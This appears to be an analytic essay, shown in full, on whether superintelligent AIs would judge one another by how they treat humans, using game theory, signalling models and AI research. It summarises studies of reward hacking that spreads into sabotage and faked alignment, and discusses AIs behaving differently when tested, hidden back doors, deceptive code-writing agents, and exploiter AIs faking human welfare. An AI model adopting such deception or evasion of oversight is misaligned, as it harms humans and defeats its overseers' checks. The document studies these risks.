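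MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a similar split without planting a trigger. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, researchers at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. The model also began to sabotage work and pretend to share its developers' aims. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks it did on its own, so its conduct in conversation would have been misleading about its conduct on those tasks.

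The researchers also prevented most of the spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but misaligned behaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Because cheating was permitted, the model seems not to have drawn a general lesson from it about what kind of agent it was. This matters for humans because AIs might agree among themselves that taking from humans is allowed. An AI that robbed humans under such an agreement would break no rule its peers recognised, so the habit might be less likely to spread to its dealings with other AIs.

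There is less evidence about whether models treat AIs and humans differently. Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI Bias*, asked language models to choose between products, scientific papers and films based on descriptions written by humans or by language models. The models chose the items with machine-written descriptions more often than human judges did. That could disadvantage people who compete with AIs to be chosen by a model, but it may reflect a preference for a writing style rather than for other AIs. The models also had nothing to gain in the experiment by cheating humans or AIs.

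### Agents that can redesign themselves

People can't easily choose to be kind only to those who can return the favor. If guilt or sympathy makes someone generous in a dictator game, it will probably affect their other decisions too, including some in which generosity doesn't benefit them. The correlations found in humans may exist largely because the same feelings influence behavior in many situations. A superintelligence that could change its own dispositions would have less reason to let its conduct in one relationship affect its conduct in another.

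Current training methods make that separation harder than it sounds. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally. They succeeded only when they penalised changes in its behaviour on other subjects. Without that penalty, the model learned to misbehave more generally, which was a simpler and more stable solution. An AI trained without such a penalty might therefore be less selective about whom it mistreats than would serve its interests. But if researchers can already train a selective model this way, a superintelligence could probably do the same to itself.

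An AI that exploited everyone would have a reason to redesign itself. It would lose valuable dealings with its peers, so it would gain by exploiting only those who couldn't respond. An AI that cared about humans would want to go on caring. Self-redesign would therefore tend to make general exploiters selective but leave general cooperators unchanged.

In the three-type example, the weight was 0.23 when 40 per cent of AIs were selective agents. If nine in ten general exploiters made themselves selective, general exploiters would fall from 20 to 2 per cent of AIs, and the weight would fall to about 0.02. An AI that mistreats humans would then treat a strong observer well 92 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for one that treats humans well.

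The evidence from states is less sensitive to redesign, because it doesn't depend on feelings that carry over from one relationship to another. The leaders Press studied asked what the other side could do and what it stood to gain, and those questions would still apply even if the other side had rewritten itself the day before. A record of past conduct would be less reliable, since it might describe an agent that no longer existed. If A had changed itself, even a long history of fair dealing with B would lose some of its value, and B might then have a new reason to look at how the changed A was treating humans.

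## Inspecting another AI directly instead of judging its record

An observer studies another agent's record because it can't see directly what that agent will do. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs may be able to, because one AI could inspect another's mind and check whether it would steal. If inspection proved hard, AIs might redesign themselves so that others could verify their honesty, or two of them might oversee the construction of a third that both trusted. Humans couldn't take part in these arrangements, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

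If AI B could tell by inspecting AI A how A would treat it, A's treatment of humans would add nothing to B's forecast, and a predictive rule would ignore that treatment. How likely this is depends on what inspection can reveal, and the most precise work on that question is about simple programs.

### Programs that read each other's code

Suppose two players meet once in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does, so both defect.

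In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a game in which each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing a move. He called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which cooperates only with programs whose code is identical to its own. Two copies get 2 each, and a player who submits anything else against CliqueBot gets at most 1. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect.

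Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, designed FairBot, a program that can recognise cooperators however their code is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If its logic proves only true statements, no program can exploit it.

It is harder to see what two FairBots would do, since each needs a proof about the other before it cooperates. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. Suppose a formal system can prove that if a particular statement has a proof, then the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can also prove the statement itself.

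1. If there is a proof that FairBot 1 cooperates, FairBot 2 will find it and cooperate.
2. If there is a proof that FairBot 2 cooperates, FairBot 1 will find it and cooperate.
3. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both do cooperate.
4. Step 3 follows from the two programs' code, so the system can prove it. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both cooperate.
5. Both programs find this proof, and both cooperate.

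The two FairBots can use different programming languages and even different systems of logic. A practical version would search only for proofs up to a certain length, and the argument still works if that limit is high enough.

A program's default action affects the outcome. FairBot defects unless it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, examine the reverse program, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. They show that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout two programs also swaps what the programs do. Since two FairBots cooperate, two copies of the more trusting program defect against each other. When the trusting program meets FairBot, it cooperates and FairBot defects.

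### An agent that exploits the defenceless

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. FairBot gets a payoff of 2, although it could have got 3 by defecting, at no risk. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot would cooperate with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

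| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | cooperates | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| PrudentBot | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates |

Suppose B is a FairBot reading A's code. Whether A is a FairBot or a PrudentBot, B finds a proof that A will cooperate, so B cooperates too. Only PrudentBot would exploit CooperateBot, but that doesn't affect B's decision. PrudentBot is therefore a selective agent that can prove its reliability to its equals, which shows that Yudkowsky and Soares' honest farmer who robs his hens is a consistent design.

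Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot's defection against CooperateBot with the example of a person who has a cold. She would rather stay at home than infect her friends, though the virus would spread further if she went out. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, she is in a prisoner's dilemma with a CooperateBot, yet nobody thinks she should spread the virus in return for it not making her sicker.

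They mention two exceptions. Negotiating with a virus could make sense if it could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly. And someone who cared enough about viruses would not be in a prisoner's dilemma with them. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence might spare humans if they could predict what it would do and respond, or if it cared about them, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect neither condition to hold.

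A program that reads its partner's code can also consider how that partner would treat third parties. PrudentBot has to do this to cooperate with FairBot and exploit CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that no program that reasons about behaviour as FairBot does can do both if it looks only at how its partner would treat it. PrudentBot examines how its partner would treat DefectBot, and uses the answer to identify programs it can exploit.

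Another program could use similar information to protect CooperateBot, by cooperating only with programs that cooperate with it. This would be an incentive rule, because the test would not help the program predict how its partner would treat it. Such a rule is mathematically possible because programs can reward or punish any feature of another program's code. This is one reason Barasz and colleagues find no program that does best against all others.

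### Running a copy of the other agent

An AI could also find out what another would do by running a copy of it. If two programs both try this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed that each program cooperate without running a simulation with some small probability, and otherwise simulate the other and copy its choice. If that probability is 5 per cent, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 levels on average. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) lists this design, FairBot and variants of PrudentBot among programs that cooperate with their own kind.

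Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study a simpler case in which only one side can simulate the other and has to pay to do so. Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI is honest, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it isn't, Bobble takes her savings and the profit, a total of $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects Bobble to cheat, so she doesn't use the AI.

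Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox first. In the cooperative equilibrium, she runs this test five times in six and otherwise trusts Bobble without it. Bobble cheats 7 per cent of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000, so both are better off than if she had walked away.

Some cheating persists because checking costs money. If Bobble never cheated, Alice would stop paying to check, and Bobble would then start cheating. When simulation gets cheaper, Bobble's rate of cheating falls by one percentage point for every $1,000 off the price, but Alice doesn't simulate more often.

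If inspecting A took a lot of resources, B might look at A's treatment of humans to decide whether to inspect it. That would help only if some AIs were more inclined to cheat than others. In the trust game, cheating 7 per cent of the time is a calculated gamble that any self-interested company would take, so knowing how Bobble had treated weaker customers would not help Alice.

Simulation could also remove one of B's better reasons to look at how A treats humans. B might worry that it will one day be as weak as they are, and A's treatment of them suggests how A would then treat B. But B could test this more directly by running a copy of A in a simulated world where B had already lost its power. Unless the copy realised it was in a simulation, its behaviour there would be much better evidence than A's treatment of humans.

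### Redesign and a jointly built AI

An agent that wants others to trust it can make itself easier to inspect. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) mentions that a robot's owner could do this by making the robot easier to understand or by paying part of the cost of simulating it.

The trust game suggests that an agent might make itself only somewhat easier to inspect. Alice will simulate Bobble only if it costs less than $20,000, so Bobble has a strong reason to bring the cost below that. But in the cooperative equilibrium Bobble earns $25,000 on average whether simulation costs $1,000 or $19,000, and Alice gets all the benefit of any further reduction. At $19,000, Bobble would still cheat 19 per cent of the time. Competition for partners could push AIs to allow more inspection, but A would still need to show B only how it treats B, and could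 leave out its plans for humans.

A jointly built AI would remove the need to trust A. In the game-theory part of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe two superintelligences supervising the construction of a third and gradually handing it power until it could carry out their agreement itself. They compare this to two rulers sealing an alliance through a marriage and a child, though they say a jointly designed AI would be far more dependable.

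Suppose two AIs, A and B, built a new AI to represent both their interests. The new AI would protect humans if A or B cared about humans and was willing to bargain for them. A's past treatment of humans would matter little to B, because A would no longer control what happened next.

### Language models with visible strategies

Experiments with language models give some idea of how well AIs can use this kind of openness. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to judge from the code whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated, or would exploit that partner.

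OpenAI's o4-mini did best. It was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed the programs' names and comments, and 84 per cent when they also scrambled all the remaining names in the code. Programs that made random choices were harder to judge. Newer models would probably do better, but even a small error rate would matter to an AI that a single betrayal could destroy.

In a second experiment, agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other. After each of ten matches, the agents saw their opponent's code and could rewrite their own. Their programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first match and much less after that, relying more on how the opponent had played. This suggests that past conduct can stay useful even when agents can see each other's code. But the experiment involved no third parties, so the only conduct an agent could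 consider was the opponent's conduct toward the agent itself.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to deceive. Only these agents often wrote programs designed mainly to mislead a reader, though they didn't earn much more than their opponents. When the researchers simulated evolution among the agents, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over in the prisoner's dilemma, so making code visible did not reliably eliminate deception. In a coin-collecting game, agents that simply maximised their score drove out both types.

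*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) bears more directly on how AIs would treat the defenceless. Each strategy is a short text that every player can read. A dictator either splits 60 units equally with a recipient or takes everything, and Claude Opus 4.6 decides what the dictator's text implies for that recipient. Each strategy plays both roles against every strategy, including itself. Because extra units matter less to someone who already has many, the recipient gains about five times as much from sharing as the dictator loses.

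The table shows five of the nine strategies.

| Strategy | Whom it shares with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Those who would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators, but not those who share with everyone | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Those who would share with someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Everyone | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Nobody | 40.4 |

Mirror resembles FairBot, and Cooperation coalition resembles PrudentBot. Chivalry, which takes from anyone who would take from the defenceless, is the protective program that Barasz and colleagues' mathematics allows for.

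Glass then let successful strategies become more common, starting from 2,000 random mixtures. In about 80 per cent of cases, Mirror, Cooperation coalition and another conditional strategy ended up with a third of the population each, and Generous nearly disappeared. In the other 20 per cent, Chivalry survived and Generous kept about 17 per cent of the population. To survive, Chivalry usually had to start with at least 10 per cent of the population plus 1.3 times Cooperation coalition's share.

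Agents that can read one another's strategies can therefore protect the defenceless, if enough of them try to from the start. But Mirror did well in both outcomes, and its choices don't depend on how its partners treat anyone else. Protecting others also requires less sacrifice in the game than it would from AIs. A dictator who punishes by taking everything gains from it, whereas an AI that refused to trade with one that had robbed humans would lose the trade. Generous players also have something to give when their turn as dictator comes, which humans might not.

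The result depends partly on which model applied the strategies. When two Mirrors meet, they could consistently both share or both take, and Claude chose sharing. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 agreed with at least 96 per cent of Claude's decisions across the tournament, but Mirror's cooperation still relies on a tendency these models share, whereas FairBot's follows from a proof.

### What an inspection can miss

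Barasz and colleagues did not claim that intelligent agents would cooperate in practice. Their programs exchange code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations. Guive Assadi adds that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and in this respect are more like brains than formally verifiable software. An AI could hand over its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without either side knowing what they implied.

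Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, has given human researchers nothing comparable to FairBot's proof. No known method can show from a large language model's weights that it will keep an agreement in a new situation. Even ordinary code can be too hard to analyse. Glass recounts a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, and the three best performers ignored it and played at random.

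Yudkowsky and Soares use proofs as a stand-in for more general reasoning, and they agree that AIs would not rely on them. They think superintelligences could understand each other's minds well enough without proofs. This is most plausible when a strong AI examines a weaker one. An equal might be as good at hiding its intentions as the inspector is at finding them, and a weaker AI inspecting a stronger one would be in much the same position as humans. Yudkowsky and Soares warn humans that an AI able to build robust safeguards could also make them easy to bypass later, and a weaker AI should take the same warning seriously.

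Even if B could understand A's mind perfectly, it would still need to know that it was inspecting the right one. Kovařík and colleagues note that A could supply fake code or change its code after sharing it. B could ask to monitor the machines that A runs on, but it would then have to trust those machines and whatever it used to monitor them. A might also change itself later for honest reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares say that to trust a young AI's promise, humans would have to foresee how the superintelligence it grew into would make decisions. An AI would have the same difficulty with peers that were still improving themselves.

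Being open to inspection can also be dangerous for an agent. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, two partners can start a profitable business, and one of them would then protect her earnings with a password. If the other can easily simulate her, he can learn the password and steal the money. She foresees this and never joins the business, so both would have been better off if simulating her were too difficult to be worthwhile. An AI that let a rival simulate it might give away its defences in the same way.

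A could reveal only part of itself, but this might achieve little. Duclaux and colleagues model programs that each receive incomplete information about the other. If both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are those of the original game without inspection. In a prisoner's dilemma, this means both defect. Partial disclosure could still help if such hidden changes are not always possible. In the paper's experiments, more transparency made more cooperation possible.

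Testing is a common kind of partial inspection, but if B sees only how A behaves in tests, A can behave differently elsewhere without B knowing. Tests deter cheating only if A can't tell them apart from real dealings. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to current concerns about AI systems that recognise when they are being evaluated. If B tested A in a simulated world where B had lost its power, the test would have the same weakness.

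A jointly built AI would have the same problems, because its builders would have to inspect it. Assadi points out that one builder could hide a back door that a less sophisticated partner might be unable to find. Handing over power gradually limits the damage if the new AI misbehaves early, but it doesn't help against a back door that stays inactive until the handover is complete.

### What is left for the record

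The three-type example can show how good an inspection would have to be before B could ignore A's treatment of humans. Suppose general cooperators and selective agents always pass B's inspection, since both usually treat B well, but some general exploiters also pass. The table gives the weight of A's treatment of humans once A has passed.

| General exploiters that pass | Weight if 40% of AIs are selective | Weight if 76% of AIs are selective |
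|---|---|---|
| All | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Half | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| One in ten | 0.03 | 0.007 |
| One in 100 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

If the inspection is perfect, A's treatment of humans carries no weight, however common selective agents are. An inspection that catches nine in ten exploiters removes most of that weight. B would then have reason to look at A's treatment of humans mainly when the stakes were very high, or when it suspected that exploiters had learned to pass the inspection.

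The calculation assumes that exploiters who pass treat humans no better than those who fail. But an exploiter skilled enough to deceive an inspector might also be kind to humans for show, and a clean record would then be weaker evidence that an AI isn't an exploiter. A's behavior when it had no reason to expect an examination is harder to dismiss as a show. It might have dealt with humans for years before it had any peers, or in places where it thought no other AI would ever look. If B can get a reliable account of those dealings, it has evidence of how A behaved when it saw nothing to gain by pretending, which a test announced in advance can't provide.

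## What happens when AIs behave well because they are being judged

Once AIs judge one another by how they treat humans, even an AI that doesn't care about humans has a reason to treat them well. This may make humans safer, but it also makes good treatment weaker evidence that an AI cares about them.

### When good treatment is evidence

Economists call an action a signal if people take it partly to show others what they are like. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, employers can't see how able an applicant is, but they can see whether she has a degree. Suppose a degree raises a person's pay by 10 over her career. Able people find the effort of getting one worthwhile if they gain more than 6, and less able people if they gain more than 14. Only able people then get degrees, so employers can tell that an applicant with a degree is able, even if the courses teach nothing useful.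 If the threshold for less able people fell to 9, everyone would get a degree, and employers could no longer use degrees to tell who is able.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives the general condition under which signals can sort people perfectly: the people observers most want to reward also find it easiest to do more of what observers are looking for.

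Treating humans well could meet this condition, because an AI that cares about them loses little by it, while an AI that doesn't care gives up whatever it could have taken from them. Call that amount g, and let V be what an AI gains when its peers trust it. If g is larger than V, an AI that doesn't care about humans robs them and accepts the loss of trust, so a good record is proof of caring. If V is larger, that AI does better to imitate the AIs that care, and a good record no longer distinguishes them. Observers therefore learn most from the record when the value of a good reputation is too small to stop uncaring AIs from robbing humans.

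### A game with two kinds of AI

Suppose V is larger than g. A share p of AIs are sound: they never exploit humans and would also deal fairly with other AIs. The rest are exploiters, each of which exploits humans unless it would lose more than g by doing so. Observers can judge an AI only by its record, and they trust it if the chance that it is sound is at least t.

If p is at least t, observers are willing to trust an AI they know nothing about. Sound AIs never rob humans, so an AI that did would reveal itself as an exploiter and lose V to gain g. Every exploiter therefore spares humans. Humans are protected even though all AIs end up with the same good record and observers can't use it to tell exploiters from sound AIs.

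If p is below t, this can't last. When every exploiter spares humans, an AI with a good record is still too unlikely to be sound, so nobody trusts it and exploiters have no reason to go on. When no exploiter spares them, a good record proves soundness, and every exploiter wants one. The game settles in between, with exploiters sparing humans with probability

p(1 − t) / (t(1 − p)).

At that rate, an AI with a good record is sound with probability t, so observers are indifferent between trusting it and not trusting it. They trust it with probability g/V, which makes exploiters indifferent too.

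Suppose p is 0.4, t is 0.7, g is 2 and V is 10. The two probabilities are then 0.29 and 0.2. Out of 100 AIs, 40 are sound and 60 are exploiters. About 17 of the exploiters spare humans, and about 43 rob them. Without judging, all 60 would rob them.

Making trust more valuable doesn't help humans here. If V doubled to 20, observers would trust a good record half as often, and 43 AIs would still rob humans. It would help if more of the AIs were sound or if observers were less demanding. Reputation protects humans less when observers have more to lose from misplaced trust. If an observer gains 1 by trusting a sound AI and loses L by trusting an exploiter, t is L/(1 + L), so a t of 0.7 corresponds to a loss of about 2.3. If the loss were 9, t would be 0.9 and exploiters would spare humans only 7 per cent of the time.

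### Rules that change their own evidence

Computer scientists have studied similar problems with rules for lending, hiring and school admissions. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children whose parents own many books do better at school. If a school used this to choose pupils, parents would soon buy many books and leave them unread.

In this model, a player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. A player called Contestant can then change what Jury will see, but changes subtract from Contestant's score. Acceptance scores 1 and rejection −1, so Contestant makes a change only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and subtracts less than 2.

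Jury can allow for this by asking for more. Suppose the school wants families that originally owned more than 100 books, and each book costs 0.02. A family will buy up to 99 books to get in, so the school can ask for 200. A family with 101 books will then buy 99 more, but a family with 100 won't buy the 100 it would need. The school admits the families it wanted, though some of them have bought books that nobody reads. If AIs raised their standard for the treatment of humans in the same way, the extra spending would at least go to humans.

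Finding a good rule isn't always so easy. Hardt and colleagues show that even coming close to the best one can be computationally intractable when the difficulty of changing behavior varies in complicated ways. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption, no efficient method can always find even a rule that beats its close alternatives. These are worst-case results, and they matter less when a few AIs are judging one kind of conduct.

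Observers could also keep their rule secret, so exploiters wouldn't know what to imitate. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy is reliable, because the rule may leak or outsiders may work it out from the decisions. A superintelligence could probably guess that its peers care how it treats others. Secrecy would also remove exploiters' reason to spare humans.

### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

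*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies forecasts that affect what they predict. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is risky charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. The paper calls a prediction rule stable if it is the best rule for the data that result from using it, and optimal if no other rule would have a lower average error once people had responded to that other rule.

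Their example of a biased coin shows how the two can differ. In a version with AIs, AI A would deal fairly 70 per cent of the time if AI B forecast 50 per cent, and each extra percentage point in the forecast would raise the chance of fair dealing by a fifth of a point. A forecast of 75 per cent would then come true, so it is stable. But a forecast of 83 per cent would have a lower average squared error, even though A would deal fairly only 77 per cent of the time, because the higher forecast makes A's conduct more consistent and therefore easier to predict.

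In their survey of this research, also titled *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this steering, as opposed to learning. An observer that wanted only accurate forecasts would be just as willing to steer every AI toward robbing humans as toward sparing them.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable rules to echo chambers, because the data they produce never give a reason to change them. In the two-type game, for example, no AI robs humans when p is at least t, so observers never find out how an AI that did rob humans would have treated them. A forecast can also be reliable without being useful. If B's wary treatment led half of all AIs to cheat it, a forecast that each AI had a 50 per cent chance of cheating would be right on average, but wouldn't help B choose between them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasts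 can be right in this sense about the outcomes they cause and still have the highest possible average error.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that updating a rule whenever new data arrive leads to a stable one if small changes in the rule have small enough effects on the data, given some technical conditions on how errors are scored. Exploiters in the two-type game respond much more abruptly to changes in the rule. With the numbers above, all of them spare humans if observers trust a good record slightly more than 20 per cent of the time, and none do if observers trust it slightly less often. Observers that kept updating their rule could therefore swing back and forth between trusting every good record and trusting none.

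*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that updating can work even when forecasts strongly affect outcomes. It treats the outcome as the sum of a part that doesn't depend on the forecast and the forecast multiplied by some number. If that number is 3, the influence of the first forecast triples with each update and the forecasts grow without limit. If observers divide each new forecast by 7, that influence shrinks to 3/7 of its previous size with each update. The forecasts then settle at a quarter of the independent part, which is too low but still ranks the AIs correctly.

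Judging AIs by their records works only if those records still reflect something independent of the judging, such as an AI's underlying character. Once exploiters behave exactly like sound AIs, their records are identical, and a judge who updates on those records can't tell them apart.

### Higher stakes and muddled records

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) explains why good conduct becomes harder to interpret when more depends on it. The paper distinguishes an agent's natural action, which is what it would do if nobody were judging it, from its gaming ability, which is how easily it can improve on that action to look better. If every AI exaggerated its kindness by the same amount, observers could subtract that amount. But AIs differ in gaming ability, so an AI with an excellent record might be naturally kind or just good at appearing so. As the stakes rise, observers learn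 more from the record about an AI's gaming ability and less about its natural action.

They also find that showing an agent's conduct to new observers can leave the existing ones worse informed. Suppose robbing humans is worth 2 to an exploiter and one observer's trust is worth 1.5. Exploiters rob humans, so the observer can tell who they are. If a second observer whose trust is also worth 1.5 starts watching, exploiters would lose 3 by robbing humans. Some or all of them now spare humans, so the first observer can no longer rely on a good record to rule out exploiters.

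In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik find that observers should commit to giving manipulable data less weight than it seems to deserve, because agents then have less reason to manipulate it. For example, observers who keep adjusting the weight might settle on 0.7. They could do better by committing to 0.6, even though the resulting data would justify 0.75. An observer acting alone would be tempted to use the higher weight, so several observers would probably need an agreement to keep to the lower one.

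In the two-type game, this kind of commitment would be bad for humans. In the table, as before, an observer gains 1 by trusting a sound AI and loses about 2.3 by trusting an exploiter.

| How often observers trust a good record | AIs that rob humans, out of 100 | Observers' net gain from 100 AIs |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 60 | 7.6 |
| 20% | 43 | 0 |
| 21% | 0 | −21 |

At 19 per cent, no exploiter gains by sparing humans, so every AI with a good record is sound. At 21 per cent, every exploiter spares humans, and observers trust many of them as a result. Observers that wanted a reliable record would choose 19 per cent, while those that wanted to protect humans would choose 21 per cent and accept the losses. A predictive rule and an incentive rule therefore lead to opposite policies, although both are based on the same conduct.

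### When robbing humans doesn't cost an AI its peers' trust

In the two-type game, only AIs that are dangerous to their peers rob humans. Selective agents also rob humans, but they are safe for their peers. Suppose 40 of 100 AIs are sound and the other 60 would rob humans if they lost nothing by it. Observers care only whether an AI is safe for them to deal with, and they still require a 70 per cent chance that it is. If at least 42 of the 60 are selective, an AI that robs humans is at least 70 per cent likely to be safe for its peers. Observers therefore keep trusting it, so it gains g without losing V, and all 60 rob humans.

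Observers could still deter robbery by treating any AI that robbed humans as a general exploiter. Every AI would then spare humans, so the observers' assumption would never be tested. But if selective agents and general exploiters were equally likely to rob humans by mistake, there would still be at least a 70 per cent chance that an AI that robbed humans was safe. An exploiter planning to betray its peers might also be especially careful to keep its record clean, which would make open robbery even weaker evidence of danger. Observers would therefore have to shun an AI that they expected to treat them well in order to maintain the threat.

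An AI may also have better ways to earn trust. *Too cool for school?* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 2002) describes countersignalling, in which people of middling quality signal to set themselves apart from those below them, while the best don't bother. This can happen when observers have some other, imperfect information about quality. Similarly, *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) finds that when some employers can partly judge ability for themselves, some able workers skip the education that would have proved it and go to those employers.

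If AIs could partly inspect one another, selective agents would be the most likely to stop sparing humans. They could show their peers that they deal fairly with the strong, so they would no longer need a good record with the weak. Sound AIs would keep sparing humans because they never did it as a signal.

### Whether sparing humans is too cheap to prove anything

An AI might also want to impress observers it has never met, such as AIs built by aliens. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes sending a message into space that asks aliens to treat an AI better if it has treated its creators well. One objection is that sparing humanity would prove nothing about a very powerful AI, because it would give up so little. An AI that controlled a galaxy of 100 billion stars could leave humans the solar system and give up only about one part in 100 billion of what it had.

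The two-type game partly supports this objection. If p is below t and g falls from 2 to 0.001, observers trust a good record only 0.01 per cent of the time. But the share of exploiters that spare humans stays at 29 per cent, because the formula for that share doesn't include g. So when an AI gives up very little by sparing humans, its good record is worth almost nothing to it, but humans are no less safe. If p is at least t, every exploiter still spares humans, however little it gives up by doing so.

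A bad record also reveals more about an AI when a good one would have required little sacrifice. An AI that destroyed humanity to save one part in 100 billion would show that it gave almost no weight to humans or to what its peers might think.

An AI could reply to the objection by being more generous. A billionaire who gives away half her fortune proves more than one who gives away a thousandth. Extra generosity would separate sound AIs from exploiters if it were a bigger sacrifice for exploiters, which is plausible because a sound AI values what humans do with the resources. Frankel and Kartik, in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, calculate how much of the gains people use up by signalling this way. In the cases with a simple formula, the share is B/(B + S), where B measures how steeply the reward rises with a better reputation, and S measures how quickly the sacrifice shrinks for better types.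 If B and S are equal, signalling uses up half of the gains. Economists count this as waste, but here some of what is used up would go to humans.

However, an AI that wants to be trusted will look for the way to prove itself that uses the fewest resources. If its peers could inspect its code and confirm that it keeps agreements, it would have no reason to give humans half a galaxy to prove the same thing. It has more reason to be generous when inspection would expose weaknesses that a stranger could exploit, because others can see how it treats humans without learning how it works.

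### Whether an AI could fake human welfare

Distant observers might also be easy to fool. An AI could kill all humans and fabricate evidence that they were thriving, or keep them alive but alter them so that they always looked content. If observers expected this and had no way to check, they would ignore any evidence of human welfare, and AIs would have no reason to treat humans well or to produce such evidence.

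*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) shows how checks can make easily faked evidence useful again. In one example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or lie about her assets at a cost of 0.2. If the lender catches her lying, she loses 2. When the lender catches 5 per cent of lies, lying costs her 0.3 on average, so she lies. When it catches 40 per cent, the average cost rises to 1.0, so she earns the credential. The lender needs to catch only 20 per cent of lies, because the deterrent is the chance of detection multiplied by the loss.

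If treating humans well takes 2 units of an AI's resources, faking it takes 0.5, and getting caught loses the AI another 10, observers need at least a 15 per cent chance of catching it to deter faking. If good treatment takes only 0.6 units, a 1 per cent chance is enough, because faking saves only 0.1. So when good treatment takes few resources, it is a weak signal, but AIs also have less reason to fake it.

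The chance may be below 1 per cent if the observers are many light years away. An AI that treated humans well would have reason to make this easy to check, by inviting visitors or keeping records that are hard to alter. It couldn't alter radio signals that humans sent before it existed, but those could show only that humans had once existed. Observers would also have to avoid punishing honest AIs by mistake. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that when checks sometimes catch honest people, the best amount of checking is just enough to deter cheating.

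### Sincere kindness and lasting protection

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti distinguish gaming, which changes only what observers see, from improvement, which changes the underlying facts. Suppose an exploiter spares humans so that other AIs will trust it. This is gaming from the other AIs' point of view, because it would still cheat them if it got the chance, but it is a real improvement for the humans, who keep their land and their lives. If the exploiter only faked the humans' welfare, it would be gaming from both points of view.

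Observers therefore need to know whether an AI is sincere, while humans mainly need it to keep treating them well. Humans also need observers to check for more than human survival, because an exploiter judged only on that has no reason to give humans more than they need to stay alive.

Insincere kindness lasts only while the trust at stake is worth more to the AI than what it could take. That could change if the AI became too strong to need its peers, if those peers disappeared, or if it found a more valuable use for what humans own. If such a change had a 1 per cent chance of happening in any decade, the chance that an exploiter would still be sparing humans after a thousand years would be about 37 per cent. A sound AI would have no reason to stop treating humans well when its peers' opinion stopped mattering, so over a long enough time humans also have a stake in whether the AI is sincere.

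## Whether powerful AIs would gain from a rule that protects humans

A powerful AI might condemn the robbery of humans even if the robbery gave it no evidence of how the robber would treat other AIs. It could want a rule against robbing the weak because of the rule's effects. For example, if it expected to grow weak one day, it would be better off if AIs had stopped robbing the weak by then. Yudkowsky and Soares' point about the honest farmer and his hens wouldn't rule out this motive, because an AI that had it wouldn't be trying to work out who is a thief.

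### Fear of being next

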